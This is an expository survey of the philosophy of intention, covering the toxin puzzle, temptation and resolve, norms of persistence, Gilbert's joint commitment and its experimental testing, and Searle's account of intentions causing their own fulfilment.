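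People who think like Gauthier would leave the billionaire's house much richer than people who think like Bratman. This is a good reason to want to be a person who would drink, but it isn't clearly a reason to drink. The philosopher Howard Sobel objected that, on Gauthier's view, adopting an intention makes an act rational "just like that".

Mintoff takes Gauthier's side more seriously, because less bizarre cases have the same structure. Someone offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. You agree, take the money and mow the lawn, and nobody thinks you are irrational. But the owner is relying on you and would have a complaint if you didn't mow, whereas the billionaire does not care what you do in the afternoon. A defender of Bratman can say that your reason to mow the lawn comes from what you owe its owner, not from your intention.

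Holton takes a middle position. He agrees with Bratman that you could not form the intention if the billionaire's offer were a single event. But he imagines a perverse god who regularly gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to suffer pointlessly afterwards. Parents might then sensibly train their children not to reconsider in such cases, and the children could form the intention because they would expect to carry it out without reconsidering. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, replies that this changes nothing, because on each occasion you can still foresee that you will feel like an idiot for having made yourself ill when the reward was already yours. This is a fair reply if the person reflects on what she is doing, but Holton proposes training the children not to reflect.

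### One beer and a book

In the toxin puzzle, you have a reason to form an intention but no reason to act on it, whereas a plan threatened by temptation was worth carrying out from the start. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, discusses both because he thinks that, on a good theory, people should keep their intentions when tempted but should not drink the toxin.

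Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, retells Bratman's example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner and also likes good beer. If she has more than one beer, she cannot concentrate on her book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and after dinner she will again want to read. She knows all this in advance, so she learns nothing new at dinner. A calculation like Mara's would not protect her plan either, because at dinner Ann would count the second beer as a gain.

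A planner whom Bratman calls "sophisticated" makes only plans that she expects to favour when the time comes, so she could not even plan to have just one beer. A resolute planner would stop at one beer, as Ann should, but she would also drink the toxin. Bratman instead proposes the no-regret condition, under which Ann should keep her intention if she would later be glad she had kept it and would regret having dropped it. She meets this condition because by bedtime she will care about the book, but you do not meet it in the toxin case because you would never regret having refused the toxin.

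One objection is that Ann does prefer the second beer while she is at the table. If it is rational to do what one most prefers at the time, she is irrational to refuse it, even if she will be pleased at bedtime that she did. Bratman replies that Ann is a planner, whose point of view includes how she will look back on the evening. But this requires a reason for giving her bedtime preference more weight than her preference at dinner, and the reason can't be just that it comes later. In one of Hinchman's examples, a man is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents for the rest of his life. He intends to spend a last loving week with them first, and he can do so rationally even though he knows he will permanently regret it.

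Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* discusses Holton's work on temptation at length. Holton argues that people who expect to give in to a temptation tend to become convinced that giving in is worthwhile, since otherwise they would have to think themselves stupid. In his example, Homer decides to start running every morning from Saturday. When the alarm goes off, he is comfortable, he has had a draining week, and he begins to wonder whether he really wants to be a runner. If he reconsidered now, he would decide to stay in bed, and that decision would be rational given what he would then believe.

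Homer therefore needs what Holton calls a resolution, which combines the intention to run with a further intention not to let anything deflect him from it. He gets up because he has resolved to, without asking again whether running is a good idea. On this account, resisting is not irrational at the time, because he never judges that it would be better to stay in bed. This also fits Bratman's restricted theory, which lets people disregard what seems obvious if they have a special reason to distrust their judgement, as Homer does in a warm bed. The account works less well for Ann, who is not mistaken about the beer or the book but prefers the beer for an hour.

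Schwenkler raises two difficulties. Homer could never list beforehand all the exceptions his resolution has to allow for, such as a sprained ankle or a night spent looking after sick children. He therefore has to think a little about whether this morning is an exception, and the temptation to stay in bed can corrupt that thought too.

Schwenkler also argues that people often give in without reconsidering anything. He describes an academic who decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. The academic gets coffee, answers some emails, reads a chapter that might be useful and reformats the bibliography. By twenty to twelve the paper is one paragraph and one footnote longer. The academic never decided not to write, since a productive morning might include any of these things. Refusing to reconsider could not have helped, because the decision was still in place. The thought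 of later regret could not have helped either, because the academic did not realise that the morning was slipping away. This seems to be a common way of failing to do what one intends, and resisting it takes good judgement about what the decision requires.

### A story for a later self

Hinchman thinks that neither Bratman nor Holton explains why the later point of view matters when a person forms an intention. He distinguishes regret from disappointment. Mara may go to the concert, find it dull and be disappointed without thinking that she was foolish to follow her plan. But when she forms her intention, she has to expect that she will not regret having relied on it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, calls this kind of regret "trust-regret".

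He compares forming an intention to telling a story. The person who will act on Friday is a character in it, and the audience is a still later self who looks back on the whole sequence and judges whether it makes sense. The man who will join the cult can tell a story about giving his parents their due while he still loves them. His intended audience is someone who can appreciate what he owes them, not the person he will become. In the toxin case, you cannot tell yourself a believable story in which you make yourself ill for money you already have.

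The comparison also suggests how Ann could keep to her plan at the table. She may find it absurd just then, as an actor may find a stage direction absurd, but still carry it out because she has a feeling for how the whole evening should go. Hinchman admits that he has not fully explained why it is rational for her to let this feeling influence her when she acts. His account also seems too elaborate for small decisions. A driver who decides to take the left fork usually does so, probably without telling any story about it.

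### A norm of persistence?

The same driver features in a dispute about whether it is irrational to drop an intention for no reason. Both branches lead to her destination equally quickly. She decides to go left, but at the fork she turns right, either because she has forgotten her decision or because she abandons it for no reason. *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* (2020) sets out the range of opinion and defends a rule it attributes to Bratman, on which it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks there is no rule against dropping an intention for no reason. Broome, Luca Ferrero and Sarah Paul accept weaker rules than Bratman's.

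Broome's rule is that someone who intends to do something must later either still intend it or be reconsidering it, unless something has cancelled the intention. Altner explains that reconsidering an intention cancels it, as does coming to believe that one has already carried it out or cannot do so. People break this rule only when they lose an intention without thinking about it. The driver breaks it if she forgets her intention, but she could have turned right without breaking it if she had first reconsidered which way to go.

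Altner thinks Broome's rule is too weak, and argues from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France, whom Altner calls Paula. She has to choose between joining the Free French and looking after her elderly mother, and neither set of reasons outweighs the other. In the morning she decides to join. By evening she feels so bad about her mother that she reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels that she is betraying her political ideals and switches back. She might go on like this until she can do neither. She never breaks Broome's rule, because she reconsiders before each switch. Under Ferrero's rule, as Altner presents it, she should reconsider only if she would now reach a different decision. This does not stop her either, because she might decide differently whenever she thinks about it.

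On Altner's own proposal, Paula should reconsider only if she gets information that would have changed how she assessed her options when she first deliberated. She already knew that she would feel bad about leaving her mother, so that feeling is no reason to reconsider, but a sudden decline in her mother's health would be. The proposal also covers Ann's case, since she knew before dinner that she would want a second beer.

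Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that the driver who turns right has done nothing irrational, because the right branch serves her purposes just as well. He adds that if forgetting an intention were irrational, people would have a reason not to decide things early. Suppose you have fifty such turns ahead and get irritable if you make too many decisions while driving. It is sensible to decide all fifty now, even if you will remember only forty.

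Tenenbaum's harder case is Larry, who finds being a professional footballer and being a stay-at-home father so different that neither is better, and an extra cost of 200 dollars for one would not make the other better. He decides on football and spends 200 dollars on a ball and net. The next day, without any new reason, he decides to be a stay-at-home father instead and spends another 200 dollars on an instructional DVD. Larry seems foolish, but if he is happy as a father, as he expected, it is hard to say that he should have stuck to football. Tenenbaum suggests that we think him foolish because we imagine him continuing to switch, at 200 dollars a time, until he is poor. That would be irrational, but it does not follow that switching once is. Similarly, someone who accepts every drink at a party will make a fool of himself, but this does not mean that he should refuse each one.

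Tenenbaum could say the same about Paula, whose individual changes of mind do no harm until there are too many of them. But Paula needs some way of telling when to stop, just as a guest at a party needs some way of telling which drink to refuse. A good habit of reconsideration would keep her from reopening the question on the first evening, when she has learned nothing. Tenenbaum argues against a norm that forbids dropping an intention without reconsidering it, and against one that forbids changing one's mind for no reason when reconsidering it. He does not, for now, reject the idea that people should be disposed not to reconsider, although he doubts that the practical benefits of this disposition could make it a requirement.

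## In what sense does a decision bind the person who made it?

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, argues that decisions bind the people who make them. On this view, Mara's decision to go to the concert binds her, even though she can call it off whenever she likes. In Gilbert's example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, later absent-mindedly walks the other way, and scolds herself when she notices. Gilbert thinks the criticism is fair because Sophia made a mistake. She had not changed her mind about the café, even if she had chosen it on a whim.

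### Standing decisions

Someone who makes a decision puts herself under what Gilbert calls a personal commitment. She then has "sufficient reason" to act on the decision, meaning that, all else being equal, she will act on it if she responds properly to everything that bears on the case. In a 2018 interview, *Margaret Gilbert (UC Irvine)*, Gilbert calls this constraint "peremptory" and adds that contrary inclinations do not make all else unequal. If Mara has decided to go out on Friday, she may feel more like staying at home when the day comes, but while her decision stands, it would be a mistake to stay at home just because she feels like it. If she had a high fever, going out might be imprudent, and then all else would not be equal.

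Only Mara can remove her commitment, and she can do it simply by changing her mind. Once she has, she has no commitment left to break, so Gilbert can accept Davidson's point that Mara would owe herself no apology.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, says that either a "standing, unrescinded decision" or a "current intention" commits a person. A decision stands until the person rescinds it or the time for acting on it has passed, so she can forget it and still be committed. Gilbert's wording suggests that an intention commits a person only while she has it. Mara, for example, might intend to lock her front door on Friday without ever having decided to. If that intention faded, she would have no decision to rescind and, it seems, would no longer be committed.

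Desires do not bind in either way. In his lecture *Joint Action*, Stephen Butterfill points out that not acting on an intention is generally a failure of some kind, whereas not acting on a desire generally isn't. When Mara goes out on Friday, her wish for a quiet evening goes unsatisfied, but she has made no mistake. She also can't rescind a desire. She could drop her plan to go to the concert, but she couldn't stop wanting to hear the band just by changing her mind.

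### A constraint or a role

Bratman and Gilbert agree that Mara's decision settles what she will do on Friday. Bratman explains this mostly by the role an intention plays in her planning, and the norms he adds concern how her intentions fit with each other and with her beliefs. Gilbert instead describes a constraint on what Mara does. If Mara forgot about the concert, little of the role Bratman describes would remain, because she would no longer be looking for tickets or turning down dinners. On Gilbert's account, the decision would still stand, and Mara would be making a mistake by staying at home.

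Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, finds a similar difference between Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts of people acting together. Bratman describes a lasting state that guides what people do. Gilbert describes something more like having made a promise that nobody has since fulfilled or cancelled, which consists in a past act. The comparison with a promise also fits Mara's decision, since forgetting a promise does not release the person who made it.

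Gilbert's account looks vulnerable to the bootstrapping objection, because she thinks a decision can give people sufficient reason to do something they lacked sufficient reason to do before. She replies that a decision is not a reason in the sense many philosophers have in mind, which is a consideration one would weigh before deciding. Mara could not have weighed Tuesday's decision while she was still making it, so it adds no weight to either side of her deliberation.

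This leaves it unclear what Mara should do if her reasons for staying at home weigh 6 and her reasons for going weigh 5. If all else is unequal whenever she has more reason to stay, her decision to go matters only when her reasons are balanced. If small differences don't count, she ought to go although she has more reason to stay, which looks like bootstrapping after all. Gilbert could answer that Mara is free to change her mind and stay at home, but that it would be a mistake to stay without changing her mind. On this reading, the constraint is close to Broome's requirement that a person carry out an intention or repudiate it.

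A sceptic would deny that Sophia made any mistake. *On the Normativity of Intentions* describes a view on which failing to carry out an intention is blameworthy only if the balance of reasons favoured carrying it out. On this view, Sophia did nothing wrong if the café she was walking towards was just as good. Annoyance at her absent-mindedness would explain the hand on her brow equally well.

### Wicked decisions

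Gilbert does not think that personal commitment is specifically moral. In *Joint Commitment* she imagines regularly giving food to a homeless person near her house without ever promising or deciding to continue. He now relies on her, so she may be morally required to go on, but the requirement does not come from a decision. Conversely, someone who decides to commit murder has committed himself to doing it, even though he ought not to, all things considered.

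In *Joint Action*, Butterfill gives two reasons for separating the commitment involved in an intention from morality. Intending to do something abhorrent adds nothing to the moral case for doing it. Other people may criticise someone for doing wrong, but they are not usually entitled to criticise him for failing to do what he intended.

Miller, in a review of Gilbert's 2014 book, also called *Joint Commitment*, calls this kind of normativity "thin" and compares it to the way a judgement can fail to be true. In his example, one thief asks a stranger for directions while the other is supposed to take the stranger's wallet. The second thief forgets because he is distracted by the stranger's handsome face. His partner can rightly complain that he made a mistake, even though everyone else should be glad he made it.

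### Committing two people at once

A personal decision binds the person who made it only weakly, because she can undo it whenever she likes. Suppose Mara asks a friend, "Shall we go to the concert together?" and he answers, "Yes, let's." According to Gilbert, they have now made a joint commitment. Each has openly expressed readiness to commit them both, and this is common knowledge between them, which means roughly that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. People can also make a joint commitment without making an agreement. Jake and Kirsten do so if Isobel tells them to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

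On Gilbert's account, people who make a joint commitment create a single commitment together, not a pair of personal ones. She also denies that they create it by making conditional commitments, such as "I'll go if you will." Roth (2004) points out in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* that if Bob is committed to walking only if Sue is, and Sue only if Bob is, then Bob's commitment depends on itself, and it is not clear that he is committed to anything.

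She says that people commit themselves to intend something "as a body", meaning that they try, through their individual actions, to emulate a single agent with that intention. This does not require a group mind. She extends the idea to belief with the example of Betty and Joe, who are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, Betty must not look amazed, whatever she privately thinks of his talents.

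Only the people who made a commitment can rescind it. Mara can cancel her Tuesday decision on her own, but she and her friend have to cancel their joint commitment together, unless they agreed beforehand that either could drop out. Gilbert notes that "rescind" may be the wrong word for a joint commitment that formed without an agreement, because such a commitment may not end at a definite moment.

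### The hill and the road to the shops

Gilbert uses joint commitment to explain what people mean when they say "we intend". In one of her examples, Alice asks Ben what he is doing this afternoon, and Ben gestures towards Celia and says, "We're going shopping." If Alice took him to mean that he and Celia each intend to go shopping, he might correct her with some irritation. Ben and Celia have a shared intention, and Gilbert proposes three criteria that any account of shared intention has to meet.

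Gilbert's disjunction criterion is that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to help carry it out. Suppose Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway but doesn't yet tell the other. When Pam meets them and asks how far they intend to go, Olive says that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks that this is true. She also argues from agreements, which she thinks are enough to create a shared intention. Since people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it, as Bratman himself points out, she concludes that they can share an intention without having the personal ones.

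The concurrence criterion is that, unless people have arranged otherwise, nobody can change or end a shared intention, or drop out of it, without the others' consent. For example, Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to do some shopping. Halfway there, Queenie stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, because they are on their way to the shops. He might not have objected if she had asked whether he minded. Queenie can decide to stop walking, but she can't release herself from the shared intention just by deciding to.

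Finally, the obligation criterion is that each person owes it to the others to do their part. Earlier on the same walk, Queenie slows down, and Rom asks her to hurry up or they won't get any shopping done. She says "Sorry!" and walks faster, which shows that she accepts his standing to complain. Standing is different from justification. If a rebuke would make Queenie seriously ill, it would usually be wrong for Rom to rebuke her, but he would still have the standing to do so. A robber who says "Give me your money!" has no standing to demand it, even if his threat works.

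Gilbert explains this standing by saying that people who make a joint commitment put their "dibs" on one another's future actions. Rom already owns Queenie's walking, in a sense, and can demand it as his. Like a personal commitment, the obligation is not a moral one. If Ulrich and Vance share an intention to do something evil, each owes it to the other to do his part, although neither ought to do it, all things considered.

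### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman tries to build shared intentions out of personal ones. On his 1993 account, as Gilbert summarises it, Mara and her friend share an intention to go to the concert if they meet three conditions:

1. Mara intends that they go, and so does her friend.
2. Each intends that they go because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

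Mara and her friend need not have the same plan. Mara may want to take the tram and her friend a taxi, but each must avoid a plan that rules out the other's, so they will have to discuss it. Bratman thinks a shared intention helps people coordinate what they do and gives them a framework for bargaining, and these personal intentions can do both.

On Bratman's theory, the hikers stopped sharing an intention to reach the top as soon as Ned changed his mind. Bratman's theory and Gilbert's both require people to help each other, to adapt when something goes wrong and to keep going when they lose enthusiasm. Smith argues that the main practical difference is in how a shared intention can end. On Bratman's theory either person can end it by dropping their part, while on Gilbert's they have to carry it out or agree to end it.

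Bratman accepts that people who share an intention often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these obligations come from ordinary morality. If Mara's friend has encouraged her to rely on him, he would wrong her by not turning up. Bratman appeals to a principle that T. M. Scanlon proposed to explain why people should keep promises. Roughly, if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, you must do it unless she releases you or you have a special justification.

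He also gives examples of shared intentions without obligations. In one, two people enjoy singing duets together, but each has publicly reserved the right to stop at any time. In another, someone agrees to play tennis only because the other player threatens to blow up his house. Gilbert answers that the singers have made a side agreement to act as if they had no obligations. She thinks the threatened player owes the other a game, but may reasonably decide not to turn up. These answers are consistent, but they make her claim hard to test, because whenever an obligation seems to be missing, she can say people have set it aside or have a good enough reason to ignore it.

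### Roth's middle position

Roth agrees with Gilbert that participants in a shared activity have special commitments to one another, which he calls "contralateral". In an example he takes from her, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast. A passer-by might think Jack is inconsiderate, but Jack could tell the passer-by to mind his own business. He can't say that to Sue, because her complaint is part of how they go for a walk together.

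Roth doesn't think Scanlon's principle can explain this. People who know each other well often act together without anyone giving or wanting an assurance. The principle also puts too much weight on consent. Suppose two people are painting a house, and one insists on going out to buy special brushes. The other knows that the new brushes will be worse than the ones they have, and that the shop will be closed anyway, but lets him go because he is stubborn. Since he has permission, his leaving doesn't violate Scanlon's principle, yet they are plainly no longer working together as they should.

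But Roth thinks Gilbert is wrong that nobody can withdraw without everyone else's consent. He describes positions in between, such as the view that people may withdraw on their own but the others can challenge them. This seems closer to ordinary life. If Mara's friend rings on Friday to say he's too exhausted to face the concert, she may ask him to reconsider, but it would be strange for her to say he needs her permission to stay at home.

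Roth also holds that each participant is committed to what they are doing together. It would be incoherent for someone to say "We're going to Vegas by car" while refusing to drive, if he knew that the only other person in the car couldn't drive. Similarly, Ned would sound incoherent if he told Pam, "We intend to go to the top, but I'm turning back halfway." Gilbert can explain this without giving up her disjunction criterion, because she thinks a joint commitment gives each person an individual commitment to do their part. Ned's private decision to turn back conflicts with that commitment, even though he no longer personally intends to reach the top.

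Roth proposes that people who act together can act directly on each other's intentions, much as they act on their own. When Mara buys a ticket on Thursday, she acts on the decision she made on Tuesday without making it again. If her friend has decided that they should meet at seven, she can perhaps act on his decision in the same way.

### Testing the intuitions

Gilbert and Bratman disagree about whether Olive told Pam the truth, and much of the dispute depends on that. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill complains that Gilbert relies on "informal observation including self-observation" and on her own sense of the matter. He calls it ridiculous to think that merely walking with someone gives a person a right to their continued company.

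In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) presented Gilbert's stories to people recruited online. In the first experiment, 92 people each read one version of the hill story and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that Olive's statement was accurate. In the second, 91 people read versions in which Olive said "We will walk to the top of the hill" instead of mentioning an intention. In the third, 63 people read a story about two tennis players who tell a friend that they are playing five sets, although in one version both have secretly decided to stop after two. They rated the accuracy of the players' statement on the same scale. Participants in all three experiments also rated how far the pair had a commitment to finish what they had planned.

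| Average rating out of 5 | Neither has changed their mind | Both have secretly changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, first wording: statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 |
| Hill, first wording: commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 |
| Hill, second wording: statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 |
| Hill, second wording: commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 |
| Tennis: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 |

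If most people shared Gilbert's intuitions, the two columns should be about the same, but they differ significantly in every row except the one on the accuracy of the tennis players' statement. Ratings of whether the pair had an obligation hardly differed between the versions, perhaps because "obligation" seemed too strong a word for a hike or a game of tennis.

These results matter more for Gilbert than for most philosophers, because she holds that people who share an intention understand that it obliges them. But some participants may have given Olive a lower rating for misleading Pam, which is different from saying something false. Michael and Butterfill also point out that both hikers had changed their minds. Even if a shared intention ends when everyone has privately given it up, one person might still be unable to end it alone.

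An earlier study by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar came closer to testing the concurrence criterion. Their participants thought that someone leaving a joint activity should tell the other person but did not have to ask permission. This fits what Mara would expect of her exhausted friend. Guido Löhr objected that the questions used "should" for telling and "have to" for asking permission, and that people often think they should do things they don't strictly have to do.

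### Saboteurs and shoppers

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, offer two counterexamples to Gilbert's account of shared intention. In the first, a government at war asks for volunteers to build a bridge. Every volunteer is a conscientious objector who secretly wants to hinder the war. They publicly agree to build the bridge together, but one loses crucial equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and they never finish. On Gilbert's account, their agreement jointly commits them to building the bridge, so they share an intention to build it. But the official in charge would surely be right to report that they have no such shared intention.

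Gilbert could reply that the volunteers were never ready to commit, so there was no joint commitment. Kopec and Miller therefore change the story so that the volunteers are sincere at first and turn against the war later. This makes them much like Ned and Olive, and anyone who thinks that Olive told Pam the truth might also accept that the volunteers still share an intention. But this is harder to accept when a whole team is wrecking its own bridge.

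The second counterexample is meant to show that people can share an intention without a joint commitment. A shop manager tells two shoppers, who are strangers, that each will win a 500-dollar gift certificate if together they bring her all the ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can speak. Each runs to the nearer side of the shop and looks back to check that the other is doing the same, and together they succeed. Kopec and Miller think that if one shopper had wandered off to do her ordinary shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, because she had never agreed to take part. Gilbert could answer that the shoppers committed themselves when they exchanged glances, since she allows that Jake and Kirsten can commit themselves with a glance.

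That answer can't be given for an example in Miller's review. John and Mary are strangers locked in neighbouring hotel rooms with no way of communicating. Each can get a chocolate bar from a machine in the wall between them, but only if both insert their keys within five minutes, and both know all this. They insert their keys and get their chocolate. If a fly had distracted John from inserting his key, Mary would have been irritated, but Miller thinks John would not have broken any obligation to her. Gilbert could say that John and Mary don't share an intention, and that each just correctly predicts what the other will do. If Miller is right that they act together, people can act together when each is bound only by their own decision.

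## Must an intention help to cause its own fulfilment?

Bratman explains what Mara gained on Tuesday by how her decision affects her planning, and Gilbert by a constraint that lasts until she changes her mind. Searle looks instead at what has to happen on Friday for her to carry out her decision. He thinks she must get to the concert partly because she decided to go.

Searle set out this theory in *Intentionality* (1983). The chapter *Intention and action* starts from the idea that an intention is satisfied if the person does what she intends, just as a desire is satisfied if what she wants comes about. Searle thinks this is on the right track but incomplete.

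One of his examples, quoted in Zaibert's *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* (2003), is a man who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and succeeds. He did not perform an intentional action of weighing 160 pounds, because that is a state. His intentional action was something else, such as eating less. If he had forgotten his diet in October and lost the weight through an illness in December, he would weigh what he wanted to weigh, so his desire would be satisfied, but he would hardly have carried out his intention.

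Searle also compares intentions with orders. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to leave the room, and the pupil says he is leaving only because he was about to go anyway. He has not disobeyed her, but it would be odd to say that he has obeyed.

Ordinary speech does not always support Searle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on intention, someone intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. The entry counts his intention as fulfilled, although he did not skip breakfast intentionally. But "fulfilled" may mean only that what he intended came true, just as what someone desires may come true. Carrying out an intention seems to require more, and Searle's condition is a plausible account of what else is required.

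### Raising an arm

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Searle's answer is an intention in action, which he thinks makes up the action together with the bodily movement it causes. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a University of Western Ontario summary of his later work, gives "trying" as the nearest ordinary word for an intention in action.

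The experience of moving one's body and the movement itself can each occur without the other. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) describes two such cases. In the first, reported by William James, a patient with no feeling in one arm closed his eyes and tried to raise it while someone held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it had not moved. In the second, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient's brain with an electrode. The patient's hand moved, and he felt it move, but he had no experience of moving it himself.

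Searle describes what each kind of intention requires. For raising an arm, the contents are roughly these:

- **Prior intention:** I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it.
- **Intention in action:** my arm goes up, and this intention in action causes it to go up.

Raising an arm consists of an intention in action causing the arm to go up. A prior intention to raise an arm is therefore fulfilled only if it causes an intention in action, which in turn causes the movement.

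Suppose that near the end of the concert the singer says he will soon ask who wants another song, and Mara decides to raise her arm when he does. When he asks, her prior intention causes an intention in action, and her arm goes up. If instead the man beside her grabbed her wrist and lifted her arm before she could move, her desire to have her arm in the air would be satisfied, but she would not have carried out her intention.

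The intention in action is far more detailed than the prior intention. Mara can decide to raise her arm without having a particular speed or height in mind, but when she raises it, it has to go up at some speed and to some height.

Searle first called this feature of intentions "causal self-referentiality" and later "causal self-reflexivity". The later name is less misleading, because people normally refer to things with words, and Mara need not say or think anything about her intention. The intention only has to appear among its own conditions of satisfaction. Proust says that action shares this "causal-reflexive" structure with perception and memory. In perception, the causation runs in the opposite direction. To see the singer, Mara must have an experience that the singer causes, whereas to raise her arm she must have an intention that causes the arm to move.

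### Killing an uncle by accident

Requiring an intention to cause the intended result does not rule out accidents. In an example by Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. Thinking about the murder agitates him so much that he drives badly on the way to his uncle's house and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His intention caused him to kill his uncle, but he did not kill him intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

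Searle's two-step account handles this case. The nephew's prior intention requires an intention in action to kill his uncle. While driving, he had intentions in action to steer and to press the pedals, but he was not yet trying to kill anyone, so the causal chain lacks a step that his prior intention required.

The account also handles Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Pacherie explains that Searle can say the climber did not act, because he had no intention in action to let go. She adds in a note that the climber may not even have had a prior intention, unless a desire and a belief are enough for one.

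The account has more trouble with a man who means to shake as a signal to his confederate. Suppose he decides in advance to shake when the guard turns round, and the decision makes him so nervous that he starts shaking before he tries to. Like the climber, he has no intention in action. But suppose instead that the guard turns round, the man tries to shake, and trying makes him so nervous that he shakes. Now he has an intention in action, and it causes his body to shake. This meets Searle's conditions, but he still does not seem to shake intentionally.

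Pacherie adapts an example of Searle's that has the same structure. A man has electrodes on his scalp that detect when he forms an intention in action to raise his arm. They switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up his metal watch and his arm with it. His intention in action causes his arm to go up, but neither Searle nor Pacherie accepts this as an ordinary case of raising an arm. The intention has to cause the movement "in the right way", as Davidson said, and the words "this intention causes" do not specify what that way is.

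### Guidance and luck

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can specify the right way for an intention to cause its own fulfilment. Some, including Anscombe, think a causal theory cannot solve this problem. Others divide it into cases where the causal chain goes wrong before the bodily movement and cases where it goes wrong afterwards.

In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, the problem arises after the agent's movement. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man pulled the trigger intentionally, and this caused the death, but not in the way he had planned. A natural solution is to require that the result come about roughly as planned.

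Zaibert's example of Robert suggests that this is not always enough. Robert means to kill Lisa, who lives in Chicago. On a flight from New York to Seattle, he works out that he will pass over Chicago ninety minutes after take-off. At that moment he opens a door and drops a heavy stone, which kills her. Everything happens as he planned, but Zaibert thinks it is not clear that he killed her intentionally. Many people would probably say he did, because he meant to kill her and is fully to blame. Zaibert thinks "intentionally" sometimes expresses blame as well as describing how a person acted, which may explain why this case is hard to judge.

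The usual proposal for cases that go wrong before the movement, like the nervous man's, is that an intention must guide the movement as well as start it. Someone who is shaking on purpose can shake harder if his confederate doesn't notice and stop when he does, but the nervous man can't do either. The magnet also fails this test, because it pulls the man's arm all the way up regardless of where he meant to stop. If the device followed his intentions from moment to moment, lowering his arm when he wanted it lower, it would be more like an artificial limb, and it would be much less odd to say that he was raising his arm.

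Guidance of this kind occurs in many processes that are not intentional actions, so a causal theorist can appeal to it without arguing in a circle. Critics reply that this solution assumes people perform some "basic" actions, such as moving a finger, without doing anything else as a means to them. Douglas Lavin disputes whether any actions are basic in this sense.

### Is the cause part of the content?

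Searle's condition concerns what must happen for someone to carry out an intention. He also makes the stronger claim that this condition is part of the intention's content. On this view, when Mara decides to go to the concert, what she intends is to go as a result of this very intention. Many philosophers accept the condition but reject the stronger claim.

Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and McDowell objected in 1991 that Searle makes the contents of experiences and intentions too sophisticated. A baby reaching for a rattle and a dog digging for a bone both seem to act on purpose, but neither is likely to have thoughts about intentions or causes. If they had to think "this intention causes my arm to move", they could not act.

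Searle replied that his critics confuse a philosopher's description of an intention's content with the way the agent has that content. A philosopher needs the words "cause" and "intention" to state the conditions of a baby's reaching, but the baby does not need these concepts to reach. Pacherie accepts this distinction, but points out that Searle's case would be more convincing if he could explain how the causal condition gets into the content without the agent's thinking about it.

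Another objection is that the content of such an intention could never be stated in full. If Mara intends to go because of this very intention, then to state what she intends we have to say which intention it is, and its content mentions this very intention again, and so on for ever. The objection is less serious than it looks, because we can understand the sentence "This sentence has five words", and see that it is true, without replacing "this sentence" with the whole sentence. An intention might similarly involve itself without repeating its own content.

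Alfred Mele has raised the simpler objection that a condition can apply to an intention without being part of its content. Perhaps Mara's intention is just to go to the concert, and it is a general fact about intentions that people carry them out only when the intentions help cause what they do. Searle's comparison with orders can support this objection. The teacher's words, "Leave the room", mention only leaving. To obey the order, the pupil has to leave because of it, but this might follow from what obeying is. Searle thinks the order's content also includes leaving by way of obeying it, but the example does not show that he is right.

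### What a mirror can hide

Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, uses an argument about perception from Grice to show that people can be subject to a causal condition they do not notice. Suppose Mara is looking at a vase, and someone inserts a mirror so that she instead sees the reflection of an identical vase somewhere else. Her experience stays the same, and she thinks she is still seeing the first vase. But she isn't, because that vase is no longer causing her experience. Seeing a vase therefore requires that the vase cause the experience, even though Mara cannot tell from her experience whether this condition is met.

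Searle thinks intentions are similar. People don't normally experience their prior intentions as causing what they do, but they can become aware of the causal condition indirectly, by comparing ordinary movements with those that Penfield produced. He accuses some philosophers of a "phenomenological illusion", the mistake of supposing that if something doesn't show up in experience, it isn't there. For example, he can walk to a door without thinking about it or while concentrating on every step. The two feel different, but in both cases he succeeds only if his intentions in action cause his movements.

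Hubert Dreyfus objected that a skilled tennis player in the middle of a match does not represent what would count as success and only responds to a sense that her stroke could be better. Searle answers that she can succeed or fail at improving her stroke, so it still has conditions of satisfaction. He counts "anything at all that can have conditions of satisfaction" as a representation, so it need not be a sentence or picture in the head.

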